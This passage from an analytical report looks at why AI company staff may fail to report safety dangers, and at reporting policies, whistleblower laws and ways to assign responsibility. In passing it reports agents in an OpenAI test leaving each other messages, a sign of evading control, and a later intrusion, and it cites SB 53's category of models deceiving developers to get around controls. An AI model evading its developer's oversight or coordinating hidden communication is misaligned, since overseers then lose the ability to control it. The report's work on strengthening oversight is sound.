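The first person to complain usually takes the most risk, because a manager can treat a single complaint as a personality problem. The second person has someone to confirm her account. If everyone on a team is willing to support a report but not to make the first one, the team may stay silent.

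The effect also depends on whom the company dismisses. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had been prominent in OpenAI's internal arguments about safety, so colleagues had good reason to expect them to speak up. With the three gone, the remaining staff have no way of knowing which of them should speak up instead.

A vague explanation can deter more reporting than a specific one. If OpenAI had shown that a researcher sent a secret design to an outsider, her colleagues would know what to avoid. Korbak says he learned only that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. Employees who believe him may avoid outside assessors altogether because they can't tell which conversations are safe, while those who believe OpenAI have less reason to change their behaviour. The effect on reporting therefore depends on which account staff believe, whichever is true.

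Fear among colleagues can also encourage a researcher to speak up. In Campos-Mercade's experiment, participants who were willing to pay did so more often when they knew that few others in their pool were willing. Similarly, a researcher who sees that her colleagues are frightened can no longer expect one of them to speak, so if she is still willing to take the risk, she has more reason to go first.

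No one has published data on how the October dismissals affected reporting. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is in a position to hear this, but he is also a party to the dispute. OpenAI says that critical debates about safety happen there every day. The company could test both claims by comparing how many internal safety reports it received before and after October, especially from teams that had worked with the three people dismissed.

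### What a joint letter can do

In July 2026, over a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to slow AI development. Wang wrote that she had signed with 1,385 others and guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of staff at the leading AI companies, which would put the total workforce at about 14,000 to 17,000.

A letter like this makes speaking up less risky because no one has to go first in public. If a company dismissed three signatories, everyone on a letter with three names would lose their job, while each person on a letter with 1,386 names would face a risk of about 0.2%. The letter protects organisers and anyone already conspicuous less. Wang lost her job within three months of signing, although there is no public evidence that her signature played a part.

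A letter also counters pluralistic ignorance by showing employees how many colleagues share their concern. Someone who took her team's calm as a sign that the risks were under control might reconsider after seeing that half the team had signed.

In Diekmann's game, a second volunteer adds nothing, but a hundredth signature still makes a letter more persuasive. The 1,387th adds very little, so people can leave signing to others too. Wang estimates that at least nine in ten employees did not sign. Many of them may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it, so the missing signatures are not evidence of either fear or diffusion of responsibility.

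Organisers can reduce the remaining risk by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only once there are enough. An employee promises to sign if, for example, 200 others do. She doesn't have to guess whether anyone will join her, and if too few people sign, her manager never sees her name, although she has to trust whoever holds the list.

A letter that many colleagues have signed can also pressure others to sign. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. Transformer notes that Aschenbrenner, Leike and Kokotajlo appear not to have signed. When almost everyone signs, those who refuse stand out, so the last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of what people think than the first few hundred.

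"Pacing the Frontier" reported no particular hazard, which is its most serious limitation for early intervention. Readers could learn from it that many insiders were worried about the speed of AI development, but not that agents in an OpenAI test were leaving each other messages. An employee who had seen those messages could have signed the letter and still told nobody about them. She might even have felt that signing fulfilled her duty, though no study has tested whether such letters have this effect.

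Specific warnings are harder to publish because they usually contain confidential information, and only a few people may know enough to sign them. A joint report inside the company avoids the confidentiality problem. If three engineers see the same alarming test result, they can all sign one note to the person who can stop the test. One of them still has to suggest the note, but once they all sign it, each has two colleagues to back her up and none can assume that another has already reported the result.

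## Company reporting policies and whistleblower laws for AI staff

A reporting policy or a whistleblower law can help an engineer who has seen an alarming test result by making it safer for her to report it, for example by forbidding her employer to dismiss her for doing so, and by obliging somebody to deal with what she reports. Safer reporting helps even with diffusion of responsibility, because it makes it much less likely in Diekmann's game that everyone stays silent. But witnesses can still wait for each other, and a report can still be ignored. The rules that now cover AI staff do more to make reporting safer than to oblige anyone to act.

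### The companies' own policies

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows anyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, to report concerns. A safety concern can be any good-faith worry that the company's products could harm customers, other people or society. Under the policy, staff should normally discuss such concerns with colleagues first. They can also go at any time to the compliance department or its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets compliance staff exchange messages with a reporter without learning the person's name.

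OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct such as fraud or harassment:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within two business days, as a target | No time given |
| News of progress | Within 30 days, barring special circumstances | When the review ends |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Before the company assigns the case | Not mentioned |
| What the reviewers ask | Did somebody break a law or a policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |

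The missing deadline is a serious weakness. If a researcher had reported the agents' message board on 26 May 2026, she could still have heard nothing when the Hugging Face intrusion happened 46 days later, and no one would have broken the policy. A colleague who reported a fraudulent expense claim the same day should have had an update by late June.

The question in the last row would have been useful at General Motors, where nobody could say who had decided what. It would have helped much less in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI's managers had considered the warning and made a decision. Compliance staff can send a concern up to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee, but they can also conclude that the appropriate people have already dealt with it.

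Compliance staff work for the company, and the specialists they consult may include people who approved the test in question. An employee who doubts them can go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The company gives Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline as examples, but does not mention journalists or outside researchers. The same policy treats leaking to the media and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, and OpenAI made similar accusations against the three safety researchers it dismissed in October.

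OpenAI asks everyone to speak up, but the safety concerns it asks them to escalate are those that "are not being addressed through discussion and collaboration". An engineer who sees colleagues discussing a strange test result could think somebody is addressing it, even if none of them has told anyone who can stop the test. Managers have a clearer duty, since OpenAI expects them to escalate issues promptly.

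OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) already gave staff a responsibility to report misconduct. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised that version for its lack of detail about specific protections, and AIWI sent OpenAI detailed comments on it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the expanded policy as the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. However, AIWI had few published policies to compare, and it was partly judging OpenAI's response to AIWI's advice.

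Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers failures to comply with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously notify the officer responsible for these commitments, and that reports about that officer's own conduct could go to the board. This addresses the officer's conflict of interest more directly than OpenAI does. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise to check through internal and external reviews whether people follow the reporting policy, but found it unclear how the policy fits with Anthropic's internal rules on other violations.

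When reports are tied to a company's own commitments, the company can also change what counts as a breach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. If Anthropic drops a commitment, its staff can no longer report a failure to comply with it. OpenAI's definition is broader, so its staff can report a danger whether or not the company promised to prevent it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) reported that, as of July 2025, OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had published its whistleblowing policy. It listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that had not. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees. This reason is weak, because publishing the policy would also let job applicants compare it with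 other companies' policies and let outsiders check whether xAI keeps its promises. The Chinese developer Z.ai chose not to answer the institute's questions about whistleblowing.

### The laws in force

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects whistleblowers in every industry. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, added rules for frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since August 2026.

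| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former staff, job applicants, contractors and others |
| What they may report | A suspected breach of the law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | A suspected breach of EU law in the areas it covers |
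| To whom | Public bodies, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | The company, a public authority or, in limited cases, the public |
| Who must respond | Nobody | Large developers, with monthly updates on internal reports | Whoever receives the report, normally within three months |
| Protection | A ban on retaliation | A ban on retaliation, with a heavy burden of proof on the company | A ban on retaliation, with the burden of proof on the employer |

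### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 protects an engineer who has good reason to believe that her employer broke a safety rule, but not one who fears that a legal test could end in disaster. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained about this gap in whistleblower laws generally.

SB 53 narrows the gap by letting some employees report the danger itself and by turning many of a company's promises into legal duties. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If such a company promises in its framework to stop a test when agents escape their limits, but lets the test continue, it has broken the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that any employee who reports the violation can then rely on the older protection. The gap remains for most staff if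 the company never promised to manage the danger they have seen.

The employees who may report a danger also face a high threshold. The risk must be catastrophic, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

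The Tumbler Ridge killer had eight victims, far below this threshold, and the Canadian police are not on SB 53's list of recipients. The law would therefore not protect a reviewer who called them about a similar case. The message board is harder to classify. It was a sign that agents were evading OpenAI's control, but an employee who noticed it in May would have struggled to argue that it endangered 50 people or a billion dollars of property. By the time somebody can argue this confidently, it may be too late to intervene early.

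### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 protects people who report danger only if they are "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An earlier draft covered employees generally, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that later changes removed contractors too. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes a critic who had wanted broad, standard provisions and was disappointed that they covered only certain people and threats.

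A narrow definition of covered employees could in principle reduce diffusion of responsibility. If ten people see a danger and everyone knows that three of them are responsible for raising it, the other seven can stay silent without much harm, and each of the three has fewer people to leave it to. But SB 53's whistleblower section does not require any employee to report anything. It protects covered employees who do, and companies must tell them about their "rights and responsibilities".

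The definition may also discourage everyone else from reporting. Suppose each of the three covered employees would report a danger 40% of the time and each of the other seven 10% of the time, independently. Somebody then reports it about 90% of the time. If the seven conclude that reporting is not their job, this falls to 78%, and the three would each have to report 53% of the time to make up for it. The loss is worse if no covered employee has seen the danger. For example, the only person to notice odd internet traffic from a test might be an infrastructure engineer who has no formal responsibility for AI risk.

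An employee may not know whether the law covers her, since that depends on how a court would describe her job. Her employer can tell staff about their rights either by displaying a notice in the workplace or by sending covered employees a written one each year. The second option could add to her confusion, because if her teammates receive the notice and she doesn't, she could reasonably conclude that risk is their responsibility. A company could avoid this by sending everyone a notice that explains both California laws.

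OpenAI's own ban on retaliation partly fills the gap because it applies to all staff, but the company can change that policy. Transformer notes that most OpenAI employees work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason.

### Proving retaliation

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, and retaliation is hard to prove in such a case.

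Under SB 53, a covered employee has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also restrain the company while the case continues. When deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, according to FindLaw's copy of the Labor Code.

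The statute's rules help an employee only if she reported her concern to a recipient listed in the statute. METR and other outside assessors are not listed, although they may understand a technical warning better than most officials.

### Who has to act on a report

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, a lower standard than the "reasonable cause" required for protection against retaliation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

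The monthly update should make reporting seem less futile. Someone at the company also has to provide it, which is awkward if nothing has happened. The quarterly rule gets the information past a manager who might prefer to suppress it, and the exception for accused officers addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. But neither rule requires anyone to decide whether a test should stop.

The monthly and quarterly intervals are also long for a fast-moving danger. If someone had made a report on 26 May, one monthly update would have been due before the Hugging Face intrusion. If the quarterly date was equally likely to fall on any day, the directors would have had about a 50% chance of seeing that report before the intrusion, and about a 15% chance of seeing one made after the alert on 27 June.

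Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report an incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

However, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already occurred, such as deaths after a company loses control of a model. Only the fourth could trigger a report before anyone gets hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

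The reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident, but the California Legislature did not specify which employee has to know about it for that to count as discovery. One team could hold the evidence and assume that the legal department has already reported the incident to the state. GM missed a similar legal deadline by a wide margin, so giving the company a deadline is not enough unless a particular person is responsible for meeting it.

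The Attorney General's office needs someone who can judge the reports it receives. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that if an employee warns that a model could help create a biological weapon, officials have to understand the claim, test it and decide what to do. The office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert. SB 53 sets no deadline for the office to respond to an employee.

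### European rules

The EU directive protects a much wider group than SB 53. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, this group includes former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help someone report. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

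Insiders can also report directly to a public authority. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can submit reports in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. For about the first eight months, the directive did not yet fully protect people who used the tool to report breaches of the AI Act.

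The directive is also more useful to someone whose warning gets no response, and it is clearer than the "Right to Warn" letter about when a process has failed. An employee may go public if she has reported a breach and nobody has taken appropriate action within the legal time limit. She does not have to wait if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that an authority would expose her to retaliation or let evidence disappear.

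Like section 1102.5, the directive protects reports of danger only when they concern a breach of the law. The AI Act eases this limitation by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a serious danger could itself be a breach.

Geography is a bigger limitation. An engineer in San Francisco can report a concern to the EU's AI Office, but European employment law may do little to protect her if her Californian employer dismisses her. SB 53 would not protect that report either, because the AI Office is neither California's Attorney General nor a US federal authority.

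### Proposals in Congress

No US federal law specifically covers whistleblowers at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte is the main sponsor of a companion bill in the House (Fisher Phillips, *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, 2025). In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the Senate bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

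The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. The last would cover much of what section 1102.5 leaves out. Someone who suffered retaliation could go to the Labor Department or a federal court, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 1792*. The bill offers no reward, and it would do more to protect people who report than to make anyone act on a report.

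Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to introduce it again. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but notes that divided government makes the result uncertain.

Other proposals could override state law. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. It also included protections for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They later split the package into separate bills, so Congress could in principle override state rules without passing the whistleblower protections.

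One of the new bills, the FRONTIER Act, would set uniform national standards for frontier developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's office said the bill would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By November, Trahan was reportedly reworking the bill to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

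The effect on California staff would largely depend on the wording of the federal law. If Congress displaced SB 53's duties for developers but left its whistleblower section in place, covered employees could still report a catastrophic danger. But employees outside the risk teams would have less to report under section 1102.5, because there would be no state frontier rules left to breach. New federal duties could offset this, since section 1102.5 also protects reports of breaches of federal law.

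### Trade secrets, security and mistaken reports

An engineer who warns an outsider about a model may have to reveal how the company built it or how somebody could misuse it. SB 53 limits this risk by protecting only disclosures made to certain recipients. It also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report on. Given these safeguards, secrecy is a weak argument against letting more employees write to the Attorney General, though it is a stronger argument against protecting disclosures to the press, because a company can't make published information secret again.

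Some safety groups, including a few that AI companies fund, told San Francisco Public Press that too much mandatory transparency could put leading developers at a competitive disadvantage. This argument applies mostly to what companies must publish, since confidential reports to an official reveal much less to competitors. The industry was also divided over SB 53, which Anthropic supported.

Companies can also reasonably worry about mistaken reports. A researcher may misread a test and trigger an unnecessary official inquiry, which becomes more likely if the law protects people who work further from the model. But if employees lost their protection for being wrong, few would report a danger while the evidence was still incomplete. The California laws therefore require only that the employee's belief be reasonable. Employers might also fear that poor performers will file reports to make themselves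 harder to dismiss. SB 53 still allows discipline for conduct unrelated to the report, though the company may have to meet the high standard of proof.

With wider protection, staff might still raise some concerns inside the company first instead of going straight to the government. About three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation, according to *Call on AI Companies*. They may not be typical, because their information was good enough to earn an award.

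### Evidence of actual use

Very little public evidence shows how often AI staff use these channels or what happens when they do. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised totals of covered employees' reports each year from January 2027. The totals will leave out reports that stay inside a company and reports from staff whom SB 53 does not cover. AIWI's campaign asks companies to publish their policies first, and then evidence of how well those policies work.

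A simple count would be as hard to interpret as other hotline records. Companies could learn more about diffusion of responsibility by measuring how long each problem took to reach the compliance department after somebody first noticed it. If problems known to 20 people regularly took longer than problems known to two, that would suggest employees were waiting for each other to report them.

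## Rules and channels that make someone responsible for acting

The laws that cover AI staff mostly let each company decide who must act on a warning. Other workplaces have dealt with this problem for longer. Hospitals send abnormal test results to a particular doctor, Toyota lets assembly workers stop the line, American nuclear plants log the defects that staff notice, and airline pilots report their own mistakes to NASA. A law review article describes a fifth design, which holds back a report until someone else makes a similar one.

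Of the five measures, only named ownership has much evidence that it reduces diffusion of responsibility itself. The main arguments for the other four are that they remove a related obstacle or that an industry with a good safety record uses them.

| Design | What changes for the people who see a danger | Evidence that it counters diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner with a deadline and a backup | The owner has nobody to leave the warning to | Field experiments on bystanders, and hospital records |
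| Authority for anyone to stop work | They can act at once, without permission | Long use in factories, but no known test |
| A duty to record concerns, with tracked answers | Recording is routine, and somebody must reply | Long use in nuclear plants, but no known test |
| Confidential reports to an outside body | Each person's own report protects them | Long use in aviation, but no known test |
| Reports held in escrow | Nobody has to go first | Mainly theory |

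### A named owner

In the summer of 1972, researchers staged thefts of a portable radio from an unattended blanket on Jones Beach in New York. *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (Moriarty, 1975) found that people who had agreed to watch the owner's belongings were more likely to notice the theft than people who had not. Among those who noticed, the people who had agreed were also more likely to stop it. The same was true in New York cafeterias, where the thief took a suitcase. *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft* (Austin, 1979) found, in a pretest for a later series of staged thefts, that people intervened only if they had made such a promise.

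The effect on noticing is useful for companies, because an engineer who knows she will have to answer for a test's alerts has a reason to open them. But the people on the beach had made a promise to a stranger a few minutes earlier. Being listed in a company database as the person responsible may create a weaker sense of duty, especially if someone else added the name.

A warning can be more likely to go unread when it is sent to two people instead of one. Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans and X-rays at a veterans' clinic in Houston and its satellites. Some alerts went only to the clinician who had ordered the test, and others also went to the patient's regular doctor as a safeguard. After two weeks, 12% of the alerts with one recipient were still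 unopened, compared with 24% of those with two. The odds that nobody had followed up the result after four weeks were also about twice as high with two recipients.

This is worse than the usual bystander effect, in which each person becomes less likely to act, because adding a second recipient made the two together less reliable than one person alone. When the researchers phoned about neglected results, seven clinicians said, unprompted, that somebody else was responsible. The 92 neglected results led to 26 new diagnoses, 11 of them cancer.

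The clinic sent a second alert only when a trainee, a specialist or a substitute had ordered the test, so recipients were not assigned at random. Handing a patient from one clinician to another also carries its own risks. Singh and colleagues adjusted for the type of clinician, but they could not rule out every difference between cases with one alert and cases with two. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures*, a later review, describes the study as a trial in which follow-up fell because each clinician believed the other would act. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because Singh and colleagues observed existing practice and offered that explanation only as a likely one.

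They recommended that every institution publish a policy on who must act on an abnormal result. They also wanted alerts to stay on the screen until a clinician signed a statement of the action taken. The signature matters because opening an alert did not ensure action. Clinicians failed to follow up 7.3% of opened alerts, not much less than the 9.7% of unopened ones.

An AI company could send each warning to one named person, with a deadline for recording a decision. If she records nothing by then, the warning would pass automatically to a backup. She could hand it to a colleague only if the colleague accepted it. OpenAI already has a 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts, though it pages several people. Sending the first message to one person should help, because people prefer to reply to an email when they think no one else will, according to earlier work cited by Blair, Thompson and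 Wuensch (2005).

Some experimental evidence supports the automatic backup. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* describes a randomised trial of a system that identified patients whose follow-up was late. It alerted clinicians by email, then by telephone, and finally informed their clinical directors. Patients got follow-up and diagnoses sooner, but some clinicians did not respond and the system still needed other backups.

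People assigned to act on a warning can also miss it because they are overloaded or away. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which examined failures in the same veterans' health system, reports that one clinician received more than 100 notifications a day and missed test results. A colleague covering for someone else received over 200 in one day and missed an abnormal result. Biopsy results went to a clinician who was on maternity leave with nobody covering for her. An AI company would need to limit how many warnings one owner receives and check every day that each test has an owner who is at work.

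### When one owner does worse than ten witnesses

According to the equilibrium formula for Diekmann's game, if each of ten witnesses would lose a tenth as much by reporting as they would gain from a report, all ten stay silent about 7.7% of the time. A single owner who misses 10% of warnings is less reliable. Adding a backup who receives every warning the owner misses, and who independently misses 10% of those, cuts the failure rate to 1%.

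| Arrangement | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|
| Ten witnesses and no owner | 7.7% |
| One owner who misses 10% | 10% |
| An owner and an independent backup who each miss 10% | 1% |
| The same pair, if half of each person's misses have a shared cause | 5.3% |
| An owner who relaxes and misses 20%, and a backup who relaxes and misses 40% | 8% |

The 1% figure depends mostly on the owner and the backup missing warnings independently. If they use the same faulty dashboard, or have both heard that a certain alert is always a false alarm, they will tend to miss the same warnings. The pair loses its whole advantage over the ten witnesses once shared causes account for about three-quarters of each person's misses. A company can reduce these shared misses by choosing a backup from another team who receives the warning by a different route, but it can't do much about a belief that everyone in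 the company holds.

The calculation also assumes that every warning reaches the owner without a witness raising it, that the backup receives it in time to act, and that whoever acts deals with the danger properly. The last assumption fails in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where managers made a decision that OpenAI now says it would not repeat.

Naming an owner also gives the ten colleagues less reason to report. In Diekmann's game, a colleague's report then matters only when the owner would have missed the danger, which happens 10% of the time. The report is worth at most a tenth of what it was before, which only equals the burden of making it. All ten can therefore stay silent without losing anything and leave reporting to the owner. In this game, an owner improves on the ten colleagues alone only if she and her backup together miss less than 7.7% of warnings.

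Real colleagues probably wouldn't withdraw so completely, since people in Kopányi-Peuker's large groups volunteered much more often than the game predicts. But some may stop watching once a test has an owner, and they may be the only people who can see a problem that triggers no automatic alert.

Making reporting less of a burden helps to keep witnesses involved. If the burden fell from a tenth of the gain to a hundredth, the chance that all ten witnesses stay silent would fall to 0.6%, even without an owner. That is slightly lower than the chance with the owner and the independent backup. Sending a one-line message to a known address might be that small a burden for an engineer, if nobody holds it against her. She still needs somebody to send it to, so a company has reason both to appoint an owner and to make reporting easier. It also has reason to tell staff that the owner is there to receive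 their warnings, not to notice everything for them.

### Who takes the blame

A company that names an owner for a safety problem also creates someone to blame. It may be tempted to choose a junior engineer, because senior people are busy and don't want to be woken at night. She would be responsible for a danger she can't stop, since the head of the project can overrule her. An owner without authority could be nearly as useless as GM's committees, which avoided ownership altogether, and she would give her managers an excuse.

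The owner should therefore be able to pause the work herself, and her backup should outrank the people who want it to continue. After a failure, investigators should ask whether her decision was reasonable given what she knew at the time. Otherwise few people will want the role, and those who accept it will protect themselves.

Suppose the person responsible for reviewing warnings receives 100 a week and only one is serious. If the company punishes her for missing it but not for bothering her director, the easiest way for her to avoid blame is to send him all 100. He then has the same problem as the clinician with 100 notifications, and her review has achieved nothing. The company could discourage this by asking her to write one sentence on each warning about what she thinks is happening, and by checking a sample of the warnings she passed on and the ones she closed.

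False alarms also wear down conscientious people who are responsible for responding to them. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, doctors in focus groups reported many alerts that were unrelated to abnormal results and that they often considered unnecessary.

### Why more guards may mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts and officials called for more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Engineers add spare parts so that a machine keeps working when one part fails, but people, unlike spare parts, know about each other.

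Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards might backfire. Each new guard could be working for the attackers, and one traitor can defeat all the others. Guards may also make less effort because they expect their colleagues to do the job. Sagan called this social shirking, which is another name for diffusion of responsibility. Finally, managers who feel safer may take more risks.

How much shirking matters depends heavily on how fast it grows. According to Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Sagan's example begins with a lone guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn replaced this with a proportional loss, so that each addition reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. Combining the guards with the same formula as for independent witnesses gives these results:

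| Guards | Each addition costs 15 points | Each addition costs 15% | Each addition costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% |

Bunn finds a proportional loss more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run those sites evidently don't think six guards are worthless. He also points out that guards may be more effective in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and more colleagues might persuade them to stay. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which limits what a traitor can do. No public data show which curve is right.

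A computer simulation can't settle this either, since its results depend on its author's assumptions about guards. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) builds one from Sagan's hypotheses. An earlier version of the paper found that traitors could make extra guards backfire, while shirking wasted effort and made the damage from traitors worse. The designer and psychologist Donald Norman is more confident. His *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the mistake. This is a guess, because a smaller team might have missed the switches too, and the crash doesn't show how many other mistakes the reviewers caught.

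### Do two checkers see more than one?

Experiments on shared checking partly support Sagan. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and did not expect feedback on their own performance checked less and found 25% fewer failures. Even when the researchers combined both partners' findings, the pairs did no better than people working alone.

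Lower effort explains only part of that result. Two people who each find 25% fewer failures than a lone monitor should still find more between them if their misses are independent, unless the lone monitor already finds about 89% of the failures or more. The partners probably missed many of the same failures. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better.

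Checking seems to be safer when inspectors work one after the other. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, as radiologists do when they look for cancer. In one experiment, neither partner saw the other's marks, and Cymek found no sign that they reduced their effort. In the other, the second inspector saw the first one's marks and spent significantly less time searching. In both experiments, the pairs covered more of the images and found more targets than people working alone, though some groups had only about 20 participants.

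Given these results, an outside evaluator could record its judgement of a model before seeing the company's, and the company could record what each checker found. Neither measure would cost much. The second inspectors in Cymek's experiment raised fewer false alarms when they saw the earlier marks, though, so the company might show the evaluator its own judgement afterwards.

### More monitors at an AI company

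Suppose a monitoring team, a safety committee and an outside evaluator each review every dangerous test at an AI company, and each would catch 70% of problems if it worked alone. If the three were independent, they would together miss less than 3% of problems. But if each relies on the others and catches only 40%, together they miss about 22%, roughly eight times as many as the company expects.

That is still better than the 30% that one reviewer alone would miss. The three would do worse than one reviewer only if each caught less than 33%. The greater danger is that executives believe the 3% figure and approve tests they would otherwise refuse, which is Sagan's point about managers who feel safe. Ghaffarzadegan notes that Carroll, another commentator on Sagan, considered this feeling of safety the most important effect of redundancy.

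Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe the same risk for a board that helps assess AI models. Other teams may assess dangers less thoroughly if they rely on the board, and this is especially harmful when the board has time for only a quick check. They think companies could reduce the problem by making clear what they expect of each team and rewarding teams accordingly. They also suggest a chief risk officer as a single point of accountability.

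An automated monitor works the same way whether or not a committee exists, but the people who receive its alerts may pay less attention when there is one. Two monitors built from the same AI model may also miss the same things, so the second adds much less protection than it appears to. Each extra evaluator with access to a secret model could leak it or have a password stolen, a risk that resembles Sagan's worry about traitors.

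Companies could measure these effects. Bunn recommended collecting data from mock attacks on nuclear sites. Airports already insert pictures of fake weapons into baggage scans, partly to keep screeners alert. An AI company could insert fake warnings into its systems and record who acts on them and how quickly. Sending some to one named person and others to a list of eight would directly test diffusion of responsibility among its staff. Too many fake warnings would add to the overload, but a few each month would be enough to reveal any large difference within about a year.

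### Letting anyone stop the work

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord or presses a button. A signal board called an andon lights up to show where the problem is, and a team leader comes to help. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. It stops only if they haven't solved the problem by then, so most pulls cause little disruption.

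The cord makes it easier for workers to act when they are unsure, because they don't have to prove that a part is defective or persuade a manager to halt production. People pull it often, so pulling it is not an accusation. This should reduce the fear of embarrassment. Because somebody arrives within moments, workers should also be less likely to feel that reporting is futile.

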